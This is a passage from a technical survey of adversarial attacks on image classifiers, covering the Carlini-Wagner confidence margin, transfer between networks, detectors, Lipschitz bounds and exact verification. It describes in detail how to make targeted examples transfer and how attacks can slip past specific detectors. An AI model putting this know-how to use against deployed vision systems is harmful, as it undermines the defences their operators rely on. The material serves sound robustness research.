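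| κ | Carlini-Wagner, one source | Carlini-Wagner, three sources | EAD, one source | EAD, three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% (1.1) | 1.1% (2.5) | 3.6% (2.2) | 27.4% (3.2) |
| 30 | 4.8% (3.2) | 69.4% (4.9) | 32.7% (3.7) | 85.8% (5.2) |
| 50 | 51.5% (5.5) | 92.9% (8.0) | 67.2% (5.4) | 98.5% (7.7) |
| 70 | 75.8% (7.5) | 34.8% (10.9) | 82.7% (7.2) | 67.2% (10.4) |

With one source model, the Carlini-Wagner attack at a margin of κ = 30 fooled the defended network less than 5% of the time, even though transfer in the 2016 test had levelled off well below that margin. Using three source models worked much better, partly because the attack changed the images more. The direction of the change also mattered, since at κ = 50 with three sources, EAD succeeded more often than the Carlini-Wagner attack at a slightly smaller $L_2$ distance.

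With three sources, targeted success fell sharply between κ = 50 and κ = 70. Sharma and Chen do not explain the drop. The search probably cannot reach a lead of 70 for many images, so it has no successful example to return for them. Untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples showed no such drop, with success rates of 4.9%, 71.3%, 99.1% and 99.0% at the four margins.

These margins require highly visible changes to the image. The best targeted Carlini-Wagner result has a mean $L_2$ distance of 8.0, more than four times the 1.76 that the attack needed on an ordinary network at κ = 0. The mean $L_\infty$ distance is 0.987, so at least one pixel in a typical image changed from nearly black to nearly white or the reverse.

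Sharma and Chen say that EAD's examples transfer with minimal visual distortion, but the images they display were made at κ = 10. At that margin, only 39.9% of untargeted examples and 27.4% of targeted ones transferred, even with three source models. The settings that fooled the defended model almost every time changed the images much more.

Nearly all the successful settings had a mean $L_\infty$ distance well above 0.3, the limit the defence was trained to withstand, so the study also does not show that the defence fails within that limit. Sharma and Chen tried to train the defence against larger changes too, but at 0.4 and above the network's accuracy fell to 10–11%, about what guessing would give.

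### Equal margins, unequal distances

These experiments raise the margin and the distance together, so κ may appear to measure how far an example lies beyond the second model's boundary. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) provide a good test of this assumption in *TREND*. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of images. They measured how often untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples transferred between networks trained the same way.

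| Training method | κ | Transfer rate | Mean $L_2$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0 | 3.9% | 0.18 |
| SGD | 30 | 82.9% | 0.99 |
| Adam | 0 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| Adam | 30 | 25.1% | 0.27 |

The same margin of 30 moved the images almost four times as far on the SGD networks as on the Adam networks, probably because logits rise faster on the Adam networks, so the attack reaches the margin sooner and stops. The difference in transfer was even larger for another design, VGG11, with 95.1% transfer between SGD networks and 5.9% between Adam networks.

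The Carlini-Wagner examples made on Adam networks seem to have transferred poorly because they were not far enough from the original images. The mixed pairs on ResNet18 show that Adam networks are not just harder to fool. Examples made on SGD networks fooled Adam networks 88.3% of the time, while examples made on Adam networks fooled SGD networks only 14.9% of the time. Adam networks can also be good sources, since PGD examples made on them, at a mean distance of 1.43, transferred to other Adam networks 98.2% of the time.

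*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar problem with 18 ImageNet networks. On a small MobileNet, the attack almost never reached κ = 40, even though small perturbations were enough to fool it. Across all 306 source-target pairs, a larger κ improved the transfer of Carlini-Wagner examples only slightly, and they transferred less well than examples from the three other attacks tested. This comparison is somewhat biased against large margins because the study counts an attack that fails on its source model as a failure to transfer. A margin that the attack often can't reach therefore lowers the transfer rate, even if the examples that do reach it transfer well.

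A recent theoretical result sets out what a margin can guarantee. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a lower bound on the share of target models that an example fools:

$$\text{transfer rate}\;\ge\;1-\frac{2D}{\gamma^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is an idealised margin for the target class and $D$ is an upper limit on the average disagreement between models. If $D$ is 10, a margin of 5 guarantees a transfer rate of at least 20%, and a margin of 10 guarantees at least 80%. At a margin of 4, the formula gives a negative value, so it doesn't guarantee any transfer.

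The bound rises with the margin only if $D$ stays fixed. Networks may disagree more on images further from their training data, which would remove part of the gain. Multiplying the logits by ten would increase the disagreement along with the margin, so it would not make transfer more certain.

### Large image models

Most later work on ImageNet models fixes the norm bound and maximizes the margin within it. This separates the effect of the margin from the effect of perturbation size better than the 2016 test did, because the permitted change no longer grows with the margin.

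Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, found that cross-entropy levels off once the target's logit leads by about 10, so the margin stops growing. Their simplest remedy is to divide all logits by 5 before the softmax, so the loss doesn't level off until the margin is about five times as large. They ran 300 steps on 1,000 images, with an $L_\infty$ bound of 16/255, and measured how often the second model gave the target label.

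| Source model | Second model | Cross-entropy | With logits divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 29.1% | 66.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 18.4% | 47.5% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.6% | 6.9% |
| Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The change helped every pair in the table, which is good evidence that the margin matters even when the bound stays the same. But the choice of models mattered at least as much, since the rate with the same modified loss ranged from 2.1% to 77.8% across pairs.

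Increasing the margin further did not always help. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, dividing the logits by 100 gave 72.3%, less than dividing by 5. With VGG-16 as the source, larger divisors worked better. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) notes that the best adjustment differs between source models, which makes it harder for an attacker to choose one for a new model.

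The gains were also much smaller against less similar models. Weng and colleagues attacked Google's commercial image-recognition service with 100 images made on four networks at once. Dividing the logits by 5 reached the target 15% of the time, compared with 16% for an older loss that only maximises the target's logit. Against two adversarially trained networks, none of their methods reached the target more than 2% of the time.

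Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, retested the logit-margin method alongside many newer attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source and the same norm bound, the method made VGG-16 predict the target class 21.9% of the time. The rate was 8.8% on Swin and 1.6% on ViT, which are both vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and 0.1% on an adversarially trained model.

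The VGG-16 figure is only a third of what Weng and colleagues found, and different set-ups probably explain much of the gap. Weng and colleagues also resized, padded and shifted the images during the attack, whereas the benchmark does not combine methods from different categories. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, which are harder to attack. The method succeeded only 56.5% of the time even on the source model.

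Other methods in the benchmark did much better. Clean feature mixup, which mixes features of unmodified images into the source network's internal layers during the attack, reached 54.2% on VGG-16 and 21.6% on ViT. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) cites the vanishing margin as a limit on targeted transfer, but its method attacks many regions of the image as well as the whole. That method reached 64.2% on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT in the benchmark.

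Two of the three methods that Wang and colleagues list as feature-based had lower average success than the logit-margin method, although they conclude that manipulating a network's internal features consistently beats manipulating its logits. One of these two, Po+Trip, succeeded on every image on the source model but on only 5.0% on VGG-16, so success on the source model is a poor guide to transfer.

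The 2016 result therefore holds only partly for large models. A larger margin usually improves targeted transfer between similar convolutional networks, but not to the near-certain level that Carlini and Wagner saw on MNIST. On transformers and adversarially trained networks, a larger margin alone helps very little.

### Rounding, smoothing and noise

Processing an image shifts it relative to the boundary, which has some of the same effect as switching to a slightly different model. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested two simple kinds of processing. One rounds each colour value to fewer levels, and the other replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. They used 100 images per dataset and attacks that did not account for the processing.

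On CIFAR-10, rounding pixel values to 16 levels restored the correct label on 84% of the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner examples. Median smoothing over two-by-two squares restored 83% to 87%, depending on the target, but lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 94.8% to 89.3%. The network's mean confidence in the wrong label was about 98% on these examples, which with ten classes corresponds to a margin of roughly 4 to 6. So a modest margin past the boundary gives little protection against such processing.

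How well each method works also depends on the type of perturbation. Rounding restored at most 10% of the $L_0$ examples on CIFAR-10, because those change a few pixels by amounts too large for rounding to remove. Median smoothing, which removes isolated odd pixels, restored at least 85% of them.

A comparison on ImageNet suggests that the margin matters apart from the size of the change. The iterated gradient sign method and the $L_\infty$ Carlini-Wagner attack on one set of targets produced changes of similar size, with mean $L_2$ distances of 1.4 and 1.3. The network's mean confidence in the wrong label was 99.7% for the gradient sign examples and 90.3% for the Carlini-Wagner examples. Rounding to 16 levels restored only 4% of the former but 66% of the latter. The comparison is not clean, because one attack was untargeted and the other targeted, but the difference is in the expected direction.

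Two other defences did well at small margins. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports recovering the correct label on 93.94% of Carlini-Wagner examples, but its $L_2$ tests went no higher than κ = 4. *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018) describes a defence that adjusts the network's decision boundaries during training. It kept the success rate of transferred examples below 20% for κ under 10, but high-margin examples still succeeded, so the defence relies on a separate detector for those.

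### Detectors

A detector is meant to recognise and reject adversarial examples, whatever label the network gives them. Xu and colleagues built one by comparing the network's output on each input before and after their processing. A large difference suggests an attack. Their combined detector caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false alarms, again against attacks not designed to evade it. A larger margin should weaken this kind of detector, because detection works only when the processing changes the output.

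The effect of κ is less predictable for detectors that look for signs that an image is unlike normal data. *ML-LOO* (2019) describes a test of three such detectors, Mahalanobis, LID and KD+BU, against Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0, at κ = 50, and at a random mixture of odd values from 1 to 29. The mixture made the network's confidence on adversarial images similar to its confidence on ordinary ones, and none of the three detected these examples effectively. A detector that does well at one value of κ may therefore still fail when the values vary.

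*MagNet* (2017) presents a defence with one part for high-margin adversarial examples and another for low-margin ones. Both parts use a network trained to reconstruct normal images. High-margin examples tend to be far from normal images, and the network reconstructs them badly, so a detector rejects them. Low-margin examples are closer, and the classifier usually labels their reconstructions correctly. Together the two parts kept accuracy high at every margin tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

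A larger margin can also make it harder for an attack to evade a detector it targets. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also tries to fool K-density, a detector that checks how close an image's internal features are to those of normal images. At κ = 0, the attack fooled K-density, but its examples had suspiciously low confidence. Raising κ to 5 fixed the low confidence, but then none of the examples on MNIST or CIFAR-10 got past K-density. This is evidence that high confidence conflicts with evading K-density, although a better search might have found examples that achieve both.

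Very large margins leave a more direct trace. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, point out that an attack can keep raising the target's logit long after its probability has rounded to 1, until the logit is higher than any normal image produces. They call the results over-optimised and flag them with a threshold for each class:

$$T = Q_3 + k\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

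A quarter of the class's training images have logits below $Q_1$, and three quarters have logits below $Q_3$. If $Q_1$ is 8, $Q_3$ is 12 and $k$ is 3, the detector flags any image with a logit above 24. Ozbulak and colleagues chose a $k$ between 2.2 and 4.9 for each network so that the detector flagged no normal image in the training or test data.

They report that the threshold covers 26% of the "adversarial space" on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. Each figure measures how much of the range from zero to the highest logit an attack reached lies above the threshold. These are not detection rates, although their table describes them as shares of adversarial examples detected. If the highest logit were 100 and the threshold 24, the figure would be 76%, even if nearly every real attack stopped at 20.

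Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the threshold can keep the logits below it, and they propose the check only as a first filter that needs little computation. A Carlini-Wagner example is likely to trigger the filter only if κ is large enough.

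## Inputs with no adversarial example inside the norm bound

Even an attack that runs directly on a network with no detector may fail to change an image's label within a distance ε because no adversarial example exists there. An image is resistant at a norm bound ε if its minimum distance to an adversarial example is greater than ε. Resistance is specific to a network, a norm and, in a targeted attack, a target class. In an untargeted attack, an image that the network already misclassifies has a minimum distance of 0, so it isn't resistant at any bound.

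Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* that a fixed-budget attack finds nothing on a resistant image, meaning one with no adversarial example within the norm bound ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no norm bound, so it can still return an adversarial example for such an image, but one farther away than ε. The user has to compare its distance with ε. Carlini and Wagner's reported 100% success rates therefore don't show that every image had an adversarial example within a given bound. On MNIST, their mean $L_\infty$ distance was 0.13 for the easiest target, so many of the images could have been resistant at a bound of 0.05.

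Resistance also disappears as ε grows. An $L_\infty$ bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so every image with a different label has an adversarial example within 0.5.

### How the margin changes resistance

An image is resistant at bound ε and margin κ if it is more than ε away from the nearest image on which the target class leads by at least κ. That distance never falls as κ rises, so an image that is resistant at κ = 0 is resistant at every larger margin, and an image that isn't resistant at κ = 0 may become resistant at κ = 5.

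In the linear example, the target starts 10 behind and gains at most 5 per unit of $L_2$ distance, so its largest lead within distance ε is $5\varepsilon-10$.

| ε | Largest lead | Resistant at κ = 0? | Resistant at κ = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.5 | yes | yes |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | no | yes |
| 3 | 5 | no | no |

At ε = 2.5, the attacker can reach any margin up to 2.5 and none above it. An attack run at κ = 5 would find no example within distance 2.5 that meets the margin, so an evaluator would count this image as resistant, even though an image at distance 2 already has the wrong label. Robustness figures from a run with positive κ can therefore be too high even when the search is perfect.

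### A lower bound from the slope

The linear example gives an exact distance because the logit gap rises at the same rate everywhere. On a curved network, an upper limit on the rate is enough for a lower bound. Let $a$ be the starting deficit, the amount by which the target trails on the original image, and suppose that moving the image by one unit changes the logit gap by at most $L$. (This $L$ is not the one in the earlier argument about penalty weights.) After the image has moved a distance $d$, the gap is at most $-a+Ld$. The attacker needs a gap of at least κ, so

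$$-a+Ld\ \ge\ \kappa\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{a+\kappa}{L}$$

The image is resistant at every bound below $(a+\kappa)/L$, where $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantees for individual images in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For an untargeted attack at κ = 0, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) computes the ratio for each wrong class and uses the smallest as the bound. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a similar result, dividing the predicted class's lead by a measure of the network's slope.

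The slope limit only has to hold near the image. Suppose the deficit is 10 and the slope never exceeds 5 within 3 units of the image but reaches 50 elsewhere. The limit for the whole input space gives a lower bound of 10/50 = 0.2 on the distance to an adversarial example, while the local limit gives 10/5 = 2. Setting κ = 10 raises the required increase in the gap to 20, and the local limit gives 20/5 = 4. But this rules out adversarial examples with that margin only up to distance 3, because the gap could rise much faster beyond that.

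Computing $L$ exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* therefore estimates the local slope by sampling points around the image. If the steepest slope is 5 but the estimate is 4, the computed "lower bound" for a deficit of 10 is 2.5, although there may be an adversarial example at distance 2. Zhang, Chang and colleagues cite evidence that this method can overestimate the distance on networks whose gradients are misleading. Such an estimate is useful for comparison, but it does not prove that an image is resistant.

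### Confidence does not guarantee resistance

The lower bound depends on the deficit and the slope, but a classifier's confidence gives only the deficit. The table compares three images on two-class networks whose logit gap rises at a constant rate, so the bound is exact.

| Image | Deficit | Slope | Probability of the correct class | Distance at κ = 0 | Distance at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
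| A | 10 | 5 | 0.99995 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.982 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | 6 |

At ε = 3 and κ = 0, image B is resistant and image A isn't, although the network is more confident about A. Changing the margin can also change which image is harder to attack. Image C is easier to attack than A at κ = 0, but at κ = 5 it requires twice the distance that A does. This is because each unit of margin adds $1/L$ to the distance, and L is smaller for C.

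In practice, confidence can still be a good guide to distance from the decision boundary within a single network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024), Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. For each test image, they compared the gap between the predicted class's logit and the next-highest logit with the image's $L_\infty$ distance to the decision boundary. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two measures rank all images in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

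On 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85, so if there are no ties, the image with the larger lead was also farther from the boundary in 84% to 93% of pairs. On the other two networks, τ was only 0.28 and 0.43. One of these resisted attacks on 64% of test images at a bound of 8/255, more than most of the other networks did, so a robust network does not necessarily have informative logits.

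The difference matters when using confidence to pick out vulnerable images. A threshold on the lead that caught 95% of the images with an adversarial example within 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the resistant images on the 30 networks, and about 83% on the other two. For those two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate the distance using internal features, which raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

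Their distances came from an attack, so they are upper bounds, and an image that is hard for that attack can look farther from the boundary than it is. This probably did not distort the results much. A separate group of attacks gave robust accuracies that differed from the share of images with a measured distance above 8/255 by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

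The study provides little evidence about ordinary networks, where nearly every image has an adversarial example within such a bound. It also does not justify comparing confidence across networks, since their logits can be on different scales.

### The target class, pixel limits and the norm

Whether an image is resistant can depend on the target class. On ImageNet, the mean $L_2$ distance in the 2016 experiments was 0.32 for the easiest target and 2.22 for the hardest. At a bound of 1, a typical image could therefore be easy to misclassify but still resistant for some targets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* reports that, without a bound, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded close to 100% of the time even when the target was the class with the lowest probability on the original image.

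Another class can be easier to reach than the runner-up. Suppose "dog" trails "cat" by 2 and gains 1 per unit of distance, while "ship" trails by 3 and gains 3. The ship label is then 1 unit away, closer than the dog label at 2. An untargeted attack that always aims for the runner-up would miss the nearer adversarial example. Zhang, Chang and colleagues avoid this by estimating the distance to each class before choosing a direction, as DeepFool does.

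Pixel limits can make an image more resistant by ruling out some changes. In the linear example, the best perturbation is $(1.2, 1.6)$. If the second pixel can rise by only 1, it adds 4 to the gap, and the first pixel has to rise by 2 to add the other 6. This increases the distance from 2 to $\sqrt5$, about 2.24. If the second pixel is already at its maximum, the first has to rise by 10/3, and the distance is 3.33. If the first pixel also can't rise by more than 3, the gap stays at −1 or below, and the image is resistant at every bound.

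Limits on pixel values affect MNIST in particular, because most of its pixels are completely black and can only become brighter. The slope-based lower bound remains valid, since these limits only restrict the attacker, but it can be much too low for an image with many pixels at their limits.

Whether an image is resistant at a given bound depends on the norm. In the linear example, the boundary is 2 units away under $L_2$ and about 1.43 under $L_\infty$, so at ε = 1.5 the image is resistant under $L_2$ but not under $L_\infty$. Any image that is resistant under $L_\infty$ is also resistant under $L_2$ at the same ε, because no single value can change by more than the $L_2$ distance. For an image with $n$ values, the $L_2$ distance is at most $\sqrt n$ times the $L_\infty$ distance. On MNIST, $\sqrt{784}=28$, so this inequality guarantees resistance at an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.1 only if the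 image is resistant at an $L_2$ bound of 2.8.

The size of the bound can also change which network ranks as more robust. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) notes that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues ranks higher at an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3, while a version of the paper's own model would have ranked higher at 0.35. Plotting robust accuracy against the bound ε shows such reversals.

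### Training that lowers the slope

Training can make more images resistant if it lowers the slope around each image more than it lowers the correct class's lead. Hein and Andriushchenko proposed doing this with Cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which penalises differences between class scores that change steeply as the image changes. They report that it improved robustness with little or no loss of accuracy.

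Defensive distillation, by contrast, changed the scale of the logits far more than it changed the distances. A setting called the temperature controls how much distillation enlarges the logits. Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between it and the mean $L_2$ distance of their adversarial examples. This fits the ratio $a/L$, which would stay about the same if distillation raised the deficit and the slope by about the same factor.

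### Are the same images hard for every network?

The best evidence on individual images comes from verifiers, programs that try to prove whether an image is resistant at a given bound. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used one to find the largest $L_\infty$ bound at which each image is provably resistant. They tested several bounds at once and cancelled any tests that the first answer made unnecessary. For example, an image that is resistant at 0.02 is also resistant at 0.01, so the test at 0.01 can be cancelled.

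An image that was hard to attack on one of 12 fully connected MNIST networks was generally hard to attack on the others. The correlation was strong for training images and weaker for test images. Some images needed only a small change on one network but a much larger one on another. The adversarial examples for a given image also had different wrong labels on different networks. Difficulty therefore seems to depend partly on the image and partly on each network's decision boundaries.

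On 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. This distribution has a long upper tail, so a few images are resistant at bounds several times larger than the typical one, and the mean distance can be well above the distance at which half of the images stop being resistant. Adversarial training significantly increased the distances in most cases, after which they mostly no longer fitted a log-normal distribution.

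Robustness also depends on the digit. Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between the MNIST classes in most cases. A network's overall robust accuracy can therefore hide a digit that is much easier to attack than the rest.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, used attacks instead of proofs on four network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared how different attacks ranked the images by difficulty. On three of the designs, the rank correlation between the fast gradient sign method and the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means identical rankings. An image's relative difficulty on a given network is therefore not just due to one attack's weaknesses.

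They also tried to identify the images that were hard to attack on all four designs. They rated each method with a score that combines how many of the hard images it finds with how many of its choices are right, where 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-100, confidence was almost useless, scoring 0.03 for the fourth network's confidence and 0.07 for the average confidence of the other three. A detector trained on the internal features of those three networks scored 0.57. Confidence worked nearly as well as the detector for finding images that were easy to attack on every network. The fourth network's confidence scored 0.79, while the average confidence of the other three and the detector both scored 0.83.

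Many of the images that Raina and Gales labelled "robust" were probably not resistant. They gave an image this label if the fast gradient sign method needed an $L_\infty$ change greater than 0.39. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, their own attack needed a mean change of 0.019 even for the hardest target. A single-step attack that needs twenty times as much has most likely missed a much closer example. When Raina and Gales used PGD with eight steps, they lowered the threshold to 0.10, and the detector's score on CIFAR-100 fell to 0.23. The detector may have learned to recognise images on which simple attacks fail.

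### Exact verification on MNIST

A complete verifier avoids this ambiguity because, given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example within the bound or proves that none exists. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake built one for networks of linear layers and ReLUs. It uses mixed-integer programming, which solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

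For each image, the program does the following:

1. It calculates the lowest and highest input that each ReLU can receive from any valid image within ε.
2. It treats a ReLU as linear if these limits show that its input can't change sign, and gives each remaining ReLU a switch that is either 0 or 1.
3. It discards every label whose highest possible logit is below the lowest possible logit of another label.
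4. It asks a solver for a valid image within ε on which some other label scores higher than the correct one.

As an example of the first two steps, take two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2 and a ReLU whose input is $z=2x_1-x_2-0.3$. With ε = 0.1, $z$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the ReLU always passes its input on unchanged. With ε = 0.3, the pixels can range from 0.2 to 0.8 and from 0 to 0.5, so $z$ lies between −0.4 and 1.3, and the ReLU needs a switch. For a ReLU with output $y$, limits $l$ and $u$, and switch $s$, the constraints are

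$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,s,\qquad y\le z-l\,(1-s)$$

The second and fourth constraints force $y=z$ when $s=1$, and the first and third force $y=0$ when $s=0$. The four constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly, and the solver's numerical precision is the only source of approximation in how the network is represented.

In the worst case, every switch doubles the number of cases. A convolutional MNIST network in the study has 4,804 ReLUs, far too many to check every combination. At ε = 0.1, however, an average of only 121 ReLUs per image needed a switch, and for over 95% of images the solver finished without splitting any switch into two cases. The average time was 3.5 seconds per image, but it rose to 58 seconds when Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits over all valid images instead of only those within ε.

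This network's training helped a great deal because it minimised a provable upper limit on the loss within ε, which left most ReLUs unable to switch inside that region. A second network of the same design, trained on PGD examples, had 546 ReLUs that needed a switch and took 136 seconds per image. Where no ReLU can switch, a network is exactly linear, so its slope is constant. If the nearest adversarial example lies inside that region, the slope-based lower bound is exact apart from pixel limits.

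For the first network, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 MNIST test images had an adversarial example within an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.1. They found that 4.38% were already misclassified or had an adversarial example within the bound, and the other 95.62% were resistant. PGD had identified 4.11% as misclassified or vulnerable. They also got an answer for every image on three more networks of the same design, each trained for a larger bound.

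| ε | Misclassified without any change | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column excludes images that the network misclassifies unmodified, since PGD needs no search to find those. At ε = 0.1, 249 correctly classified images had an adversarial example within the bound, and PGD missed 27 of them, so the difference of 0.27 percentage points in the first row makes PGD look better than it was on the images that required a search. At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 of 2,285.

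Each row uses a different network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of ε. Within each network, Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distance, in steps of 0.01. PGD with one random start nearly always succeeded when the minimum distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε.

They suggest that this happens because PGD succeeds only from starting points that lead downhill to an adversarial example. When the nearest adversarial example is barely inside the bound, such examples probably fill only a small part of the permitted region, so fewer starting points lead to them. At the same minimum distance, PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger bounds. Tjeng and colleagues warn that training could move adversarial examples to just inside the bound, which would make a network look robust against PGD even though adversarial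 examples still existed within the bound.

These figures measure a version of PGD from 2017 and don't show how many of the same images the Carlini-Wagner attack would have missed.

### Between the proof and the attack

An incomplete verifier is faster but leaves some images undecided. It allows for more outputs than the network can produce, so its lower bound on the distance is valid but can be far too low. Tjeng and colleagues compared such bounds with exact minimum distances for 100 MNIST images on small, ordinary networks. Under $L_\infty$, the best lower bound was on average less than half the true distance. If an image's nearest adversarial example is at 0.1, the verifier might therefore rule out adversarial examples only up to 0.05. If an attack then found nothing within 0.08, we still wouldn't know whether an adversarial example existed within that distance.

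A complete verifier with a time limit has the same problem. On another MNIST network, with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, the program ran out of time on 16% of images, so Tjeng and colleagues could only place the error at ε = 0.1 between 14.36% and 30.81%. They then set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero. Test error rose by only 0.04 points, and the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%. The upper limit fell because the solver finished more often, even though it found slightly more adversarial examples.

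The program also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, and reached its time limit of 20 minutes on only 0.31% of images. At ε = 8/255, the network's error under attack was between 77.29% and 77.60%. But the network was easy to verify partly because it was a poor classifier, which misclassified 72.93% of images before any attack.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was already 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, and later programs use graphics processors and better search methods. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025, according to Le and Cao's *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). Of the competition problems that α,β-CROWN can solve, it solves most within five minutes, and extra time adds few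 more.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, so verifiers either approximate or use more computation. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distances for their convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of German traffic signs. They say that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) found that most verification algorithms support only ReLU-based networks.

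Even on MNIST, a low share of images proven robust (having no adversarial example within the norm bound) can be misleading. Le and Cao trained ten small networks that differed only in the random seed, all with about 99.4% accuracy, and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 images. At an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.007, it proved 54.3% of images robust on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points between networks. The average was 81.6% at a bound of 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008.

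Most of the unproven images are probably resistant, because a change of 0.007 is less than two steps in pixel value, and the mean distance to the easiest target on Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network was 0.13. The seed may mainly affect how quickly the verifier can prove resistance, though Le and Cao conclude that robustness itself varies enormously with the seed.

Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also make proofs wrong. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose such errors, on which 3% of the verdicts from verification tools were incorrect.

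Researchers are also extending verification to other norms. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes an $L_0$ verifier, which tries to prove that no change to ε or fewer pixels can alter the label. When each pixel contributes separately to the score, the worst case is the sum of the ε most harmful contributions. In the linear example, with changes limited to 3 per pixel, the image is therefore resistant at an $L_0$ bound of 1 for κ = 5 but not for κ = 0. In a real network the pixels interact, so the verifier divides the possible perturbations into smaller groups and calculates a bound for each.

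## Inputs on which the search fails although an adversarial example exists

Most networks are too large for a complete verifier, so evaluators usually judge an image by whether an attack can change its label. If the attack finds no adversarial example within the norm bound, the image may be resistant, or it may be a missed input, meaning that an example exists within the bound but the attack fails to find it.

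The Carlini-Wagner attack can fail on an input even when it returns an adversarial example, because that example may lie outside the distance bound set for the evaluation. Suppose the bound is 0.30, the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.28, and the attack returns one at 0.35. An evaluator who compares 0.35 with the bound would wrongly record the input as resistant.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare the evaluation of a defence to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a wrong line, without disproving the theorem. Likewise, a faulty attack is reason enough to distrust a robustness figure, even if nobody has yet found the adversarial examples it missed.

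### Defensive distillation

The best-known case is the defence that prompted Carlini and Wagner's work. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) proposes training a network on another network's output probabilities instead of on labels. For an image of a 7, the label is "7", while the probabilities might be 80% for 7 and 20% for 1. The paper argues that this extra information helps the network generalise beyond its training images, making it more resilient to small changes.

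The method adds a temperature $T$ to the softmax function:

$$F(x)_i=\frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

Training has three steps, and the temperature changes only afterwards:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as $T=100$.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on these probabilities, again at $T=100$.
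4. Use the second network at $T=1$, the ordinary setting.

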